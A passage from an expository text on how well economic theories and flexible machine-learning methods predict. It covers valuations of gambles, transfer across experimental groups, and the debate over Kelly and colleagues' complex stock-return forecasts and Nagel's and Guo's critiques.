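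The flexible alternatives, random forests and kernel regression, include no concept of risk. Kernel regression predicts mainly from the answers to similar gambles.

### How much of the predictable part a theory predicts

People disagree about what a gamble is worth, so no rule that sees only the gamble can predict every answer. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, therefore compare a theory with the best that any rule could do using the same information. They call the result completeness:

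$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{baseline error} - \text{theory's error}}{\text{baseline error} - \text{lowest achievable error}}$$

Suppose two people value the $10 gamble at $2 and $4. A simple baseline predicts the expected value, $5, and has a mean squared error of (9 + 1)/2 = 5. The best single prediction is $3, with an error of 1. If a theory fitted to many gambles predicts $4 for this one, its error is (4 + 0)/2 = 2 and its completeness is (5 − 2)/(5 − 1), or 75%.

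Fudenberg and colleagues estimate the lowest achievable error with a lookup table. For each gamble, the table predicts the average answer that people in the training sample gave for it. This works in a laboratory, where many people value the same few gambles, but seldom with data from ordinary life, where hardly any two cases have the same inputs.

By this measure, prospect theory was 95% complete, although its mean squared error of 67.38 looks poor. The best theory tested of how people try to imitate a random sequence, such as coin tosses, was only 24% complete. Predicting valuations of gambles much better would therefore require new information, perhaps about the people or the wording of the experimenter's question. Researchers studying random sequences should first look for patterns in the information they already have.

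Completeness depends on which gambles the experimenter chose, and a theory that is 95% complete on one set may do worse on another. High completeness also doesn't show whether the theory succeeded because it is right or because it could have fitted almost any answers.

### Fitting behaviour that nobody has shown

Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, separate these two explanations by making up behaviour. They took 50 two-outcome gambles from an earlier experiment and had a computer generate random certainty equivalents for them. The only restriction was that a gamble which is plainly better than another must get a higher value. They then chose the theory's parameters to fit the invented answers as closely as possible, and repeated this for many invented datasets. If *f* stands for one such dataset, restrictiveness is

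$$r = \text{average over } f \text{ of } \frac{\text{theory's smallest error on } f}{\text{baseline's error on } f}$$

A score of 0 means the theory can fit anything, and a score of 1 means it fits invented behaviour no better than the baseline.

Liang reports a score of 0.28 for a popular version of prospect theory on two-outcome gambles, which means the theory removes about 72% of the baseline's error even when the behaviour is invented. Completeness is one minus the same ratio, calculated for real behaviour, so the 95% completeness should be compared with 72%, not zero. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from separate exercises. The theory does fit real behaviour better than invented behaviour, which is some evidence for it, but most of the good fit would have been there whatever people had done.

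The score depends on what behaviour the researcher considers conceivable. A random generator that produces many bizarre subjects will make any theory look more restrictive. Fudenberg and colleagues accept that choosing the generator requires judgement, much like choosing the alternatives when calculating the power of a test.

Counting parameters would not have revealed the problem, since three or four is few for 50 gambles. Some parameters also add much more flexibility than others. When Fudenberg and colleagues kept only δ and γ and made utility a straight line, the theory fitted real answers almost as well and became substantially more restrictive. They also tested a theory of how people play an unfamiliar game, which assumes that players reason only a few steps ahead. It fitted most invented play badly and real play much better, so its success is better evidence that it describes something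 real. Prospect theory becomes more restrictive when gambles have more than two outcomes, so a good fit there would be more impressive.

Cross-validation penalises flexibility only when it harms prediction, and with enough data hardly any flexibility does. A researcher with a million answers could therefore find that the theory with the best cross-validation score rules out almost nothing.

*Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) changes how completeness treats flexible theories. The original measure scores a theory at its best-fitting parameters. The new one also allows for a probability distribution over the parameters, so a theory that permits many badly fitting values gets a lower score. *Could It Have Fit Anything?* (2026) extends both original measures to language models. Their training data may include published experiments, which could inflate their completeness,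 but it cannot include answers that a computer has just generated.

### Forty-four groups of people

Andrews and colleagues tested models on new groups, which none of these measures does. They used data from 44 groups of subjects in 14 experimental economics papers. Twelve of the papers supplied one group each, one supplied two, and a study of risk-taking around the world supplied 30. Each group gave between 72 and 8,906 answers, with an average of about 2,750. The researchers converted all prizes to dollars at rates that allow for differences in the cost of living.

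They first ran the usual test, ten-fold cross-validation, within each group. The random forest and kernel regression both had lower errors than the two economic theories in 38 of the 44 groups. The margins were fairly small, with prospect theory's error averaging 1.06 times the forest's and expected utility's 1.21 times. A researcher who chose by cross-validation would nearly always have picked a flexible method.

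Then they fitted each model to one group and used it to predict the answers of another. The transfer error is the typical size of the prediction error, measured as the root mean squared error. They tried all 44 × 43 = 1,892 ways to choose one of the 44 groups for fitting and a different one for testing.

Some groups are harder to predict than others, partly because their gambles have larger prizes. Andrews and colleagues therefore also divided the transfer error by the lowest error any of their models achieved when fitted directly to the test group. For a third measure, they divided the transfer error by the error of the same model fitted to the test group. This ratio shows how much a researcher would gain by collecting new data and re-estimating the model.

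The table gives the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the 1,892 results.

| Model | Average error within a group, relative to the forest | Transfer error ($) | Relative to the best model fitted to the test group | Relative to the same model fitted to the test group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1.21 | 2.56–16.41 | 1.04–2.14 | 1.00–1.30 |
| Prospect theory | 1.06 | 2.46–15.99 | 1.02–2.62 | 1.00–1.82 |
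| Random forest | 1 | 2.71–31.39 | 1.02–6.42 | 1.02–6.42 |
| Kernel regression | about 1 | 2.75–33.62 | 1.02–5.33 | 1.01–5.29 |

The lower limits are nearly the same for every model, so flexible methods often transfer well. In the bad cases, though, their errors are about twice as large in dollars as those of the other models. Expected utility was the least accurate model within groups, but it has the lowest upper limit in both of the last two columns. The random forest beat prospect theory in roughly 35% of the pairs, though rarely by much, and in the worst pair its error was almost 33 times as large as prospect theory's.

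These ranges are also forecast intervals, which should contain the transfer error for a new pair of groups with a known probability. The calculation assumes that groups are exchangeable, so that nothing known in advance sets the new group apart from the other 44. Adding it makes 45 groups and 45 × 44 = 1,980 possible pairs, each equally likely to be the one a researcher faces. The 1,892 observed pairs are 43/45 of these, and at least 90% of them lie inside the range. The probability is therefore at least 0.9 × 43/45, or 86%. This guarantee appears in the newest version of the paper, a chapter of *Computational Methods in Economics*, the dissertation of co-author Wu (2026). The earlier version guaranteed only 81% for the same ranges.

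Treating these 44 groups as exchangeable may not be reasonable, because 30 of them come from one study in which people in different countries valued nearly the same gambles. Pairs of groups from that study make up 870 of the 1,892 pairs, or 46%, and a group from a new paper would probably not resemble those 30. Andrews and colleagues checked whether this matters by treating each of the 14 papers as a single group. The guarantee then falls to 78%, but the economic models still transfer better.

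They also considered a new group drawn from a different population, in which any given set of answers could be up to Γ times more or less likely than in the old one. For each Γ, they weighted the observed errors in the way that was worst for each model. Prospect theory's upper limit did not exceed the forest's for any Γ. In a stricter comparison, they applied the same weights to both models' errors, chosen to favour the forest. At the 95th percentile, prospect theory still did better on the two relative measures but narrowly failed to do so on the error in dollars.

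A change of policy or a financial crisis is harder to fit into this framework. Andrews and colleagues doubt that data from before and after an intervention would be exchangeable. Their method could still apply if a researcher had a collection of similar interventions, each with data from before and after, but few economists have such a collection.

### New people and new gambles

Overfitting does not seem to explain the flexible methods' bad cases, though it is the obvious candidate. A forest might learn that one group likes prizes containing the digit 8, which would help it predict that group and hurt it elsewhere. But a forest that overfit in this way should also do badly when it moves between the 30 countries, where the people differ and the gambles hardly do. In those tests, the ranges of transfer errors were indistinguishable across the models.

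Wu reports a second test with the same data, using the 24 gambles common to all 30 countries. Each gamble is a separate group, so a model learns from everybody's answers to one gamble and predicts their answers to another. This time the economic models were far better. The test is extreme, because a forest fitted to only one gamble can predict only one number, like the tree that predicted $3 for everything. But the economic models kept their advantage when the researchers fitted every model to three or five gambles at a time.

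In the terms used for Google Flu Trends, different people mean a changed relation between inputs and outcomes, while different gambles mean changed inputs. When only the people change, a theory and a forest are wrong in much the same way, because both have learned the first group's attitude to risk. When the gambles change, the theory has a formula that connects the old ones to the new ones. (The distance term in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues measures this second kind of change, although it can't show which model will handle it better.)

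Andrews and colleagues tested this explanation by trying to predict the ratio of the forest's transfer error to prospect theory's. They used only facts about the two sets of gambles, such as the average prize, and not people's answers. A second random forest predicted the ratio with a mean squared error of 0.76, compared with 2.57 for always predicting the same ratio. The most useful single fact was whether the larger prize varied among the gambles used for fitting. In three groups, only the probabilities varied. The ratio averaged 5.47 when the models were fitted to those three groups and 1.43 for all the other pairs.

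This makes the main result less general than it looks. The three groups account for 129 pairs, or 6.8% of the total, and the upper limits in the table depend on the worst 5%. Much of the difference between 6.42 and 2.62 could therefore come from three experiments that are poorly suited to training a forest. The remaining ratio of 1.43 still favours theory, but by much less. At its worst, kernel regression's error was 6.8 times that of the best fitted model, close to prospect theory's 6.0, while the forest's was 33 times.

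Andrews and colleagues also tried cross-validation, a standard machine-learning validation method, inside the training group to choose settings such as the size of a forest's trees. The flexible methods tuned this way transferred worse to other people and gambles than they did with the software's default settings.

Liang notes that the result agrees with the cash-transfer study described earlier, in which structural models gave better recommendations for new places than flexible methods did. But Liang considers two applications too few to establish a general rule.

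### Where theories predict badly

Predicting how people value simple gambles is also a task that suits economic theory. According to Liang, theories come close to flexible methods in predicting valuations of gambles with two or three outcomes and the average rate of cooperation in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. They fall far short when people value gambles with unknown probabilities, choose between pairs of gambles, or play an unfamiliar game for the first time. In one such comparison, a leading theory of how people learn in repeated games was only about 30% complete, meaning that it missed about 70% of the predictable variation. Such a theory would have to transfer exceptionally well to be worth using in other settings.

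Theories can also fail to transfer. Level-1, a simple theory of games, assumes that each player expects the opponent to choose at random and so picks the action with the highest average payoff. It predicted play in existing laboratory games very well. Fudenberg and Liang then trained an algorithm to recognise games in which the theory was likely to fail, used it to select new ones, and paid people to play them. The theory predicted their choices poorly. Its earlier success had depended partly on which games experimenters had studied, much as a forest's accuracy depends on which gambles it was trained on.

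Economists sometimes make a theory predict as well as an algorithm by finding out what the algorithm has learned. Fudenberg and Liang looked at the games in which a flexible method had been right and level-1 wrong, and noticed that people seemed to avoid risk. Suppose one action pays 12 or 0, depending on what the opponent does, and another always pays 5. Level-1 predicts that people will choose the first because its average payoff is 6, but many people prefer the second. Once they added risk aversion, the theory matched the flexible method on the existing data and also predicted well in new games.

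That outcome makes it harder to say whether theory or machine learning did better, because the improved theory would not exist without the algorithm. Another approach lets a neural network learn the shape of the utility and weighting functions but keeps the theory's rule for combining them. Liang reports that a version of prospect theory built this way predicted choices between gambles better than the usual formulas. Nobody had yet measured how restrictive this version was, and it may rule out very little because the network can fit any curve.

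### When the training data become more varied

If flexible methods fail mainly on unfamiliar gambles, they should improve when fitted to a wider range of them. Andrews and colleagues found some sign of this when they fitted every model to three groups at a time instead of one. The forest's range of errors narrowed considerably and its disadvantage shrank, although the economic models remained more accurate. But the researchers also changed the tuning. With three groups, they could choose a forest's settings by testing it on a group it had not been fitted to, so the extra data may not explain all of the improvement.

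The variety needed depends on how the settings differ. In the hardest case, where each group contributes a single randomly chosen gamble, Wu expects a flexible method to need about as many groups as it normally needs individual observations, which could be a great many. More people valuing the same gambles would not help. Expected utility has only one parameter to estimate, so a few gambles may be enough. On this reasoning, theory's advantage should fade for gambles within the range of the training data and persist for those outside it.

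Marcel Binz and co-authors' Centaur (2025) is an attempt to supply variety on a large scale. It is a large language model trained further on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments. In nearly every experiment, it predicted the choices of participants left out of the training better than psychologists' specialised models did. It also did well when the researchers changed an experiment's story or structure, or gave it a kind of task missing from the training data.

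Critics replied that in some tasks Centaur still predicts well without the instructions in its input. It may therefore rely more on patterns in a person's earlier answers than on the instructions. This hardly matters for predicting the next participant in a familiar experiment, but it matters a great deal for predicting how people will respond to new rules, because a model that makes little use of the rules will make much the same predictions when they change.

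Theory can also supply some of the missing variety. *Teaching Economics to the Machines* describes a method that trains a neural network on artificial data from a structural model, then adjusts it using real data. The structural model doesn't have to be exactly right, because the adjustment can correct its errors. In option pricing, this method substantially outperformed both the structural model and methods that used only the data. A researcher could try the same with gambles by simulating expected-utility answers for thousands of them, including many that no experimenter has offered. A network trained this way would initially predict about $10.87 for the second gamble instead of $3.

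## Stock returns: successful forecasts and disputed reasons

Economic theories capture most of the predictable variation in how people value simple gambles. Monthly stock returns have far less predictable variation, and economists have argued for decades over whether they have any. In 2008 Amit Goyal and Ivo Welch reviewed the variables that earlier papers had used to forecast the equity premium, the return on the stock market minus the return on safe short-term debt. These included the ratio of dividends to share prices, inflation, and the extra yield on risky corporate bonds. Many had looked statistically significant in the original papers. Goyal and Welch backtested them against the historical average, which forecasts that the next premium will equal the mean of all past premiums. Most of the regressions using these variables did worse than the average, and many no longer fitted well in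 sample either.

In 2024 Goyal and Welch, with Athanasse Zafirov, repeated the exercise for 29 variables from 26 later papers, using data through 2021. More than a third of the variables were no longer significant even in sample. Of the rest, half did poorly out of sample, and only a few did reasonably well both in and out of sample.

### Weak forecasts of a real relation

John Cochrane replied in 2008 that a poor backtest does not show that returns are unpredictable. Suppose shares normally sell for 25 times their annual dividend, and the price rises to 50 times. If the ratio later goes back to 25, either dividends must grow unusually fast or prices must fall or rise unusually slowly. In American data, fast dividend growth did not tend to follow high prices, so Cochrane concluded that low returns must follow them.

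Cochrane also simulated an economy in which changes in expected returns explain all the movement in the dividend ratio. Backtests in this economy did as badly as the real ones 30 to 40% of the time. Estimation error, which also hurts exchange-rate forecasts, is enough to explain this. If a variable truly explains 0.5% of the variance of monthly returns, estimating its coefficient adds more error than the variable removes unless there are more than 200 months of data, or almost 17 years. The dividend ratio needs even more data because it moves so slowly that a decade may contain only one real swing.

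This defends the relation but doesn't help an investor, who has to trade on estimated coefficients. Cochrane accepted that the backtests were a warning to anyone hoping to time the market.

Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, take the same defence much further. They calculate how much predictability a flexible method must miss in a finite sample, and infer that at least 20% of the variance of market returns is truly predictable. Yet their own out-of-sample R-squared is negative, which means their forecasts have larger squared errors than the benchmark. In a later presentation, Chen and colleagues give a practical reason for the work, which is that a firm may be giving up too early if it abandons a project after a few methods fail on a dataset. That worry is fair, but nobody can check the 20% by forecasting, because it describes predictability that the available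 data are too few to reveal.

### Twelve thousand features, twelve months

*The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (Kelly, Malamud and Zhou, 2022; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2024) reported successful forecasts from much the same variables that had not worked for Goyal and Welch. Lazarus (2022), in a discussion of the paper with the same title, lists two possible reasons for the earlier failures. Returns may be unpredictable, or they may be predictable by a process that is very complicated or keeps changing. Kelly and colleagues start from the idea that the process is complicated.

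They took 14 of Goyal and Welch's variables and added the previous month's market return. To make each pair of features, they multiplied each of the 15 variables by a random number, added the results, and took the sine and cosine of a multiple of the sum. Repeating this 6,000 times with new random numbers gave 12,000 features. Each month they regressed the last 12 monthly returns on all 12,000 features, forecast the next return, and took a position in the market proportional to the forecast. The backtest ran from about 1930 to 2020.

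With more coefficients than observations, ordinary least squares has no unique answer. Kelly and colleagues used ridge regression, which minimizes

$$\text{mean squared error} + z \times \text{sum of squared coefficients}$$

A larger penalty *z* pulls the coefficients closer to zero. The table compares the main model with regressions on the 15 original variables. The Sharpe ratio is a trading strategy's average return above the safe rate, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. The information ratio is the average of the part of the return that holding the market does not explain, divided by the standard deviation of that part.

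| Model | Out-of-sample R-squared | Sharpe ratio (annual) | Information ratio (annual) | Worst month (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 variables, almost no penalty | −9,764% | −0.11 | −0.16 | −98.5 |
| 15 variables, strong penalty | −3.8% | 0.46 | 0.33 | −2.4 |
| 12,000 features, strong penalty | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.31 | −1.2 |

A Sharpe ratio of 0.47 is no better than the market's, which was about 0.51 over the period. The gain comes from combining the strategy with the market. The best mix, chosen in hindsight, would have had a ratio of √(0.51² + 0.31²), or about 0.60.

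The middle row is a problem for the paper's thesis, because 15 variables did about as well as 12,000 features on both ratios. Kelly and colleagues answer that the large model had smaller losses and earned some return that the small one didn't account for, with an information ratio of 0.26 relative to the small model. They also argue that Goyal and Welch used the wrong measure, R-squared. If the expected return alternates between 1% and −1% and a model forecasts 10% and −10%, its R-squared will be very poor, but an investor who follows it will always bet in the right direction, and can cut every position to a tenth without changing the Sharpe ratio.

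### Why a perfect fit need not ruin a forecast

When the penalty is close to zero, ridge regression with 12,000 coefficients reproduces all 12 training returns exactly. Infinitely many sets of coefficients would too, and the method returns the set with the smallest sum of squares. Statisticians call this ridgeless regression.

The earlier calculation of overfitting with 50 observations stopped at 40 coefficients, where the expected error on new data was 5.44. The next table extends that calculation past 50 coefficients. The inputs are uncorrelated, and the outcomes are pure noise with a variance of 1.

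| Coefficients | Error on the fitted data | Expected error on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 1.26 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 5.44 |
| 60 | 0 | 6.56 |
| 100 | 0 | 2.02 |
| 500 | 0 | 1.11 |
| 12,000 | 0 | 1.004 |

With *p* coefficients and *n* observations, the expected error beyond the peak is

$$1 + \frac{n}{p-n-1}$$

This pattern is called double descent. With 50 coefficients, exactly one set of values fits the data perfectly, and those values are usually so large that the forecasts are wild. According to *The Virtue of Complexity* (Kelly, 2025), forecasts improve again as features are added because there are more perfect fits to choose from, so the smallest one has smaller coefficients and its forecasts vary less.

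In the table, however, the error falls because the forecasts shrink towards zero, which is the right forecast for pure noise. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) make this argument against Kelly and colleagues in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*. The second descent appears even when the features are worthless, so finding it in stock returns is not evidence that the model has found a signal.

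Now let the outcome also contain a signal with variance *s*, spread evenly over the *p* features. Ridgeless regression recovers on average only a share *n*/*p* of it, and the expected error becomes

$$1 + \frac{n}{p-n-1} + s\left(1-\frac{n}{p}\right)$$

Forecasting zero gives an error of 1 + *s*. The perfect fit is better only if *s* is larger than *p*/(*p* − *n* − 1), which always exceeds 1, so the signal has to vary more than the noise. Photographs easily meet this condition because a picture's content almost determines its label, but monthly stock returns fall far short of it. The condition is less strict if the features are correlated and the signal lies in their main common movements. A well-chosen penalty also helps.

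Kelly and colleagues' main theorem covers a different and more realistic case, in which the researcher starts with only some of the relevant features. Each added feature brings the model closer to the true function. With the best penalty, both R-squared and the Sharpe ratio keep rising as features are added, provided the new features are about as informative as the old ones. Their results favour small models when a model already contains everything relevant, but they think this never happens in practice, and Kelly advises using as many features as one can compute.

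### A weighted average of past returns

The theorem doesn't say how anybody could learn much from 12 months. Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, argues that the regression in fact learns next to nothing from them. When there are far more features than months, the ridgeless forecast is approximately

$$\hat r_{t+1} = w_1 r_t + w_2 r_{t-1} + \dots + w_{12}\, r_{t-11}, \qquad w = k\,K^{-1}$$

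*k* lists the similarities between the 15 variables' current values and their values just before each of the 12 returns, and *K* holds the similarities among those 12 earlier dates. The similarity of two dates is exp(−2*d*²), where *d* is the distance between the two dates' sets of 15 values. It equals 1 if the sets are identical and falls towards 0 as *d* grows.

Take a window of three months. Most of the variables change slowly, so dates close together are more alike. Let the similarity be 0.6 for dates one month apart, 0.5 for two months and 0.4 for three. The weights then solve

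$$\begin{aligned} w_1 + 0.6\,w_2 + 0.5\,w_3 &= 0.6\\ 0.6\,w_1 + w_2 + 0.6\,w_3 &= 0.5\\ 0.5\,w_1 + 0.6\,w_2 + w_3 &= 0.4 \end{aligned}$$

which gives 0.46, 0.19 and 0.06. If the last three returns were 3%, −1% and 2%, starting with the latest, the forecast is 0.46 × 3 − 0.19 × 1 + 0.06 × 2, or about 1.3%.

The three equations contain no returns, so the regression puts the largest positive weight on the latest month whether gains in this market usually continue or usually reverse. This is a momentum strategy, a bet that recent gains and losses will continue.

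Suppose next that the variables become more volatile, so that every squared distance doubles. Each similarity is then squared, the weights fall to 0.30, 0.13 and 0.04, and the forecast from the same returns drops to 0.9%. The strategy therefore makes smaller bets in volatile periods. Kelly and colleagues observed that their model cut its position before 14 of 15 recessions and concluded that it had learned to do so. Nagel instead attributes the pattern to volatility, since the variables tend to be calmer outside recessions, which raises the weights then.

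With decades of data, the same formula would sensibly average the returns that followed earlier periods when dividends, interest rates and other predictors were similar to their current values. But in a 12-month window, the most similar period is nearly always last month.

Kelly and colleagues also rescale the features within each window, which Nagel's formula leaves out. After a simple adjustment for this, the formula's forecasts had a correlation of 0.93 with those from the 12,000 features. Nagel then tried a much cruder rule, which gives the latest return a weight of 12/78, the one before 11/78 and so on down to 1/78, and divides the total by the recent variance of the 15 variables. This rule had an information ratio of 0.39, compared with 0.26 for the features. Nagel's figure for the features is lower than the published one because he did not rescale returns by their volatility. Once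 he controlled for the crude rule's returns, the features' ratio fell to 0.10, with a *t*-statistic of 0.9.

Part of this objection had come up earlier, when Nagel edited Kelly and colleagues' paper for the journal. They thank the editor for pointing out that slow-moving variables in a short window would produce something like momentum. They replied that their strategy had significant gains over ordinary momentum, and that the most important variables were the three that move fastest: the latest returns on stocks, on long-term government bonds, and on corporate bonds relative to government ones. But fast-moving variables also contribute most to the distance between two dates, so they would matter a great deal in Nagel's account too.

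### Reversing returns and scrambled predictors

Nagel tested the explanation on two kinds of artificial data. He made returns that reverse by adding to the actual returns a random series in which a high value tends to be followed by low values in the next two months. If the regression could detect momentum in the data, its forecasts should have stopped relying on momentum here.

For the other test he kept the returns and changed the predictors. He modelled each variable as a fraction of its previous value plus a surprise, then reversed the sign of each month's surprise with a probability of one half, so a jump in inflation might become a drop. This removes most of the information the variables could contain about future returns, but leaves them as persistent as before and volatile in the same months.

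| Data | Information ratio, 12,000 features | *t* | Information ratio, Nagel's crude rule | *t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 0.26 | 2.4 | 0.39 | 3.7 |
| Reversing returns | −0.19 | −1.8 | −0.43 | −4.1 |
| Scrambled predictors | 0.23 | 2.2 | 0.39 | 3.7 |

No method could do what the reversal test requires. Even without the actual returns mixed in, the added series has correlations of only about −0.15 and −0.19 with its values one and two months earlier, and a correlation estimated from 12 observations has a standard error of nearly 0.3. The regression was therefore certain not to learn to bet on reversals. But it also lost money, which is informative because a method that found no pattern would have had a ratio near zero, whereas this one kept buying after gains.

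The results with scrambled predictors are harder to explain away, but scrambling preserves the variables' volatility, which may carry real information about returns. Kelly and Malamud had run their own placebo test with artificial variables that were persistent but equally volatile in every month, and the gains disappeared. The two sides' results are compatible. Together they suggest that much of the gain comes from the timing of volatility, and that it hardly matters whether inflation or bond yields went up or down.

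Nagel also calculates what a regression could achieve if returns did depend on thousands of features. With 12 observations, it can estimate at most 12 directions in a space of 12,000 dimensions, which contain a thousandth of the signal if it is spread evenly. The annual Sharpe ratio would be 0.017 with a realistic amount of noise and about 0.10 with none, whereas the published ratio is above 0.4. The calculation assumes uncorrelated features, which weakens the argument because Kelly and colleagues built all of theirs from the same 15 variables. Even so, the result makes it hard to believe that the gains come from estimating a complicated function.

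### The missing intercept

Guo and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. Kelly and colleagues' regression has no intercept, the constant that normally captures the average return. They assumed in their theory that this average is zero, but after rescaling by volatility it is 0.16 standard deviations a month, with a *t*-statistic of 5. Without an intercept, the regression can fit the average only through the coefficients on the features, and features that barely change within 12 months work quite well for this.

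Guo and colleagues ran the regression with an intercept, without one, and without one after subtracting each feature's mean in the window. Subtracting the means kept the features from standing in for a constant. They compared all three versions with a strategy that bets in proportion to the average return of the last 12 months. The table gives their results for 1931 to 2020, with the strong penalty that Kelly and colleagues preferred.

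| Forecast | Sharpe ratio | Correlation with the 12-month-average strategy | *t*, gain over the market | *t*, gain over the market and the 12-month average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-month average | 0.43 | 1 | 2.7 | – |
| Features with an intercept | 0.45 | 0.97 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Features without an intercept (original) | 0.46 | 0.50 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Features without an intercept, means removed | 0.12 | 0.00 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

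With an intercept, the 12,000 features add almost nothing to the 12-month average. Elmore and Strauss (2025) likewise found a correlation of 0.975 between that average and heavily penalised forecasts from random features. This follows from the method, because an infinite penalty sets every coefficient to zero and leaves only the intercept. The same effect probably explains why 15 variables with a strong penalty did so well in the original paper. In Guo and colleagues' version of that model, the forecasts have a correlation of 0.98 with the 12-month average.

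They also attribute the original result to the average, but their table only partly supports this. The original strategy's correlation with the average is just 0.50, and its *t*-statistic after allowing for the average is 1.8, only a little below the usual threshold. Nagel's account, which includes volatility, seems to explain more of what the original model did.

The benchmark that Guo and colleagues call the historical average covers only 12 months, so it differs from the one that forecast better than Goyal and Welch's variables. A 12-month average is a poor forecast. If expected returns were constant, its estimation error would add 1/12, or about 8%, to the squared error, while forecasting zero would add 0.16², or under 3%, and a 50-year average would add about 0.2%. As a trading rule, the 12-month average is another momentum strategy, so Guo and colleagues disagree with Nagel less than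 they suggest.

Guo and colleagues also question how an investor could have known which penalty to use. Kelly and colleagues kept the penalty fixed throughout and reported results for a range of values. When Guo and colleagues chose it each month by testing on the latest month in the window, the original model's Sharpe ratio fell from 0.46 to 0.35. In the version with an intercept, this procedure picked the largest available penalty in 48% of months, which amounts to discarding the features.

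### Kelly and Malamud's defence

In their reply, *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* (2025, revised November), Kelly and Malamud argue that their critics' challenges "ultimately have little bearing on the theoretical arguments or empirical findings". They distinguish nominal complexity, the number of coefficients, from effective complexity, which also depends on how strongly the method constrains those coefficients. They think the critics help to show how complex models behave in small samples and what limits their learning, but do not overturn the case for such models.

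*Virtue of Complexity*, lecture slides from Seoul National University by 양 (2025), summarises the answers in the July version. Kelly and Malamud say they deliberately left out the intercept to keep the model from picking up the well-known momentum effect, and that models with an intercept do move closely with momentum strategies. They call Nagel's crude rule a distillation of their model, meaning a simple copy based on what was already learned from the original. They are not surprised that a model fails when someone replaces the returns but keeps predictors that were never related to the new returns.

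Daniel Buncic found that simple models do better than complex ones if one includes an intercept and averages the forecasts from many random draws of features before measuring performance. Kelly and Malamud reply that an average of many simple models is itself a complex model. Álvaro Cartea and two co-authors showed that errors in measuring the predictors can cancel the benefit of complexity. Kelly and Malamud reply that enough noise will ruin any model.

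The point about distillation is partly fair, because Nagel designed the crude rule after studying the model. Its information ratio of 0.39 is therefore not independent evidence that volatility-timed momentum works. But he uses the rule to explain the model's gains, and a rule designed after the fact can still do that. The answer on reversing returns is weaker, because it explains why the model failed to find the new pattern but not why it kept betting on the old one.

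Part of the dispute is only about whether "complexity" means the number of coefficients in a model (nominal complexity) or its flexibility (effective complexity). Guo and colleagues calculate that their model with 12,000 features, an intercept and a penalty chosen from the data is typically about as flexible as an ordinary regression with 2.5 coefficients. Its performance is therefore a success for a very large model by the first measure, but for a very small one by the second.

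### How much of the past to use

Goyal and Welch's variables may have failed partly because their relation to returns keeps changing. If so, a short training window would have an advantage. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025) derives a limit on forecast error that depends on the model's misspecification, its statistical uncertainty and changes in the market. It proposes choosing the type of model and the length of the window together.

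A made-up example shows why the choice of model and the choice of window length depend on each other. Suppose that estimating *p* coefficients from *m* months adds *p*/*m* to the squared error, and that changes in the market add 0.0001 × *m*, because a longer window includes older and less relevant data. A model with one coefficient does best with 100 months, when these two errors total 0.02. A model with 16 coefficients does best with 400 months, when they total 0.08. If the small model has the wrong form, which adds another 0.05, and the large one has the right form, the totals are 0.07 and 0.08, so the small model is more accurate. If the market changes a quarter as fast, the best windows double to 200 and 800 months, the totals become 0.06 and 0.04, and the large model is more accurate. A researcher who estimated both models from 100 months of data would reject the large one in either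 case.

*Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025) studies large models when the relation they were fitted to has changed by the time they forecast. It follows Kelly and colleagues' procedure with 12 months of data but uses only 600 features, on the ground that the gains they measured stop at about 50 features per month of data.

A regression that extracts patterns from data should normally improve with more data. Kelly and colleagues' information ratio instead falls from 0.31 with 12 months of data to about 0.25 with 60 or 120. Nagel contrasts this with a related model of individual stocks, which did substantially better with 360 months than with 12, and takes the improvement as a sign that the stock model had found real patterns. The contrast fits his account of the market forecasts, but the ratio could also fall because the market changes every few years, so the length of the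 window cannot settle the matter by itself.

### What the backtest establishes

Nobody disputes the backtest itself. Nagel reproduced the published information ratio exactly when he followed the original procedure. Before trading costs, an investor who had applied this rule since 1930 would have made gains beyond those from holding the market. If the rule was the only one tried, a *t*-statistic near 3 makes pure luck an unlikely explanation.

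Whether such gains should continue depends on where they came from. If the model found a complicated but lasting relation between economic conditions and returns, an investor can hope for similar gains in future, and larger ones from a bigger model. If it was a momentum strategy, the gains should continue only while the market has momentum, and extra features would be useless. A holdout sample cannot distinguish between these explanations when both imply nearly the same position each month.

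Further successes may also fail to show whether the model learned from the data or always followed momentum. Kelly lists similar results for foreign shares, bonds, commodities and currencies, but other researchers had already documented momentum in all of these markets. Nagel's artificial returns are more useful because the two kinds of model should behave differently on them. Real markets in which returns tend to reverse would offer a similar test.

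The later record is weaker but does not refute the strategy. Nagel finds that nearly all of the gains came before the 1970s, and Kelly and colleagues report that the information ratio after 1974 is about half what it was before. A *t*-statistic is roughly the annual information ratio times the square root of the number of years. Guo and colleagues' version of the original model has a *t*-statistic of 1.3 for the 46 years from 1975, which implies a ratio of about 0.19. A true ratio of 0.31 would have given a *t*-statistic of 2.1 on average, and chance could easily explain the difference. If the true ratio is now 0.19, an investor would need about 110 years of new data to expect a *t*-statistic of 2.

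## Planetary orbits: accurate prediction without the law of motion

The argument over stock returns is hard to settle partly because nobody knows the process that generates them. Physicists do know what governs planetary orbits. Under Newton's law of gravitation, the Sun pulls on a planet with a force proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. A researcher can therefore fit a model to orbits, confirm that it predicts well, and then check whether it contains anything like that law.

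People predicted the planets' positions long before Newton. In the second century, Ptolemy placed each planet on a small circle whose centre travels around a larger one. In 1609 Johannes Kepler replaced the circles with an ellipse that has the Sun at one focus.

### Small errors and patternless errors

The econometrician Aris Spanos argues that a model should be tested by its statistical adequacy, meaning whether its probabilistic assumptions hold for the data, rather than by close fit or accurate prediction. He uses Kepler and Ptolemy to make this case in *The Curve-Fitting Problem, Akaike-type Model Selection, and the Error Statistical Approach* (2006). An ordinary regression assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution, the relation is linear, the error variance is constant, the observations are independent, and the coefficients stay the same throughout. If all five assumptions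 hold, the residuals contain no pattern.

Kepler's ellipse is easy to test this way because it becomes a straight line when one writes it as

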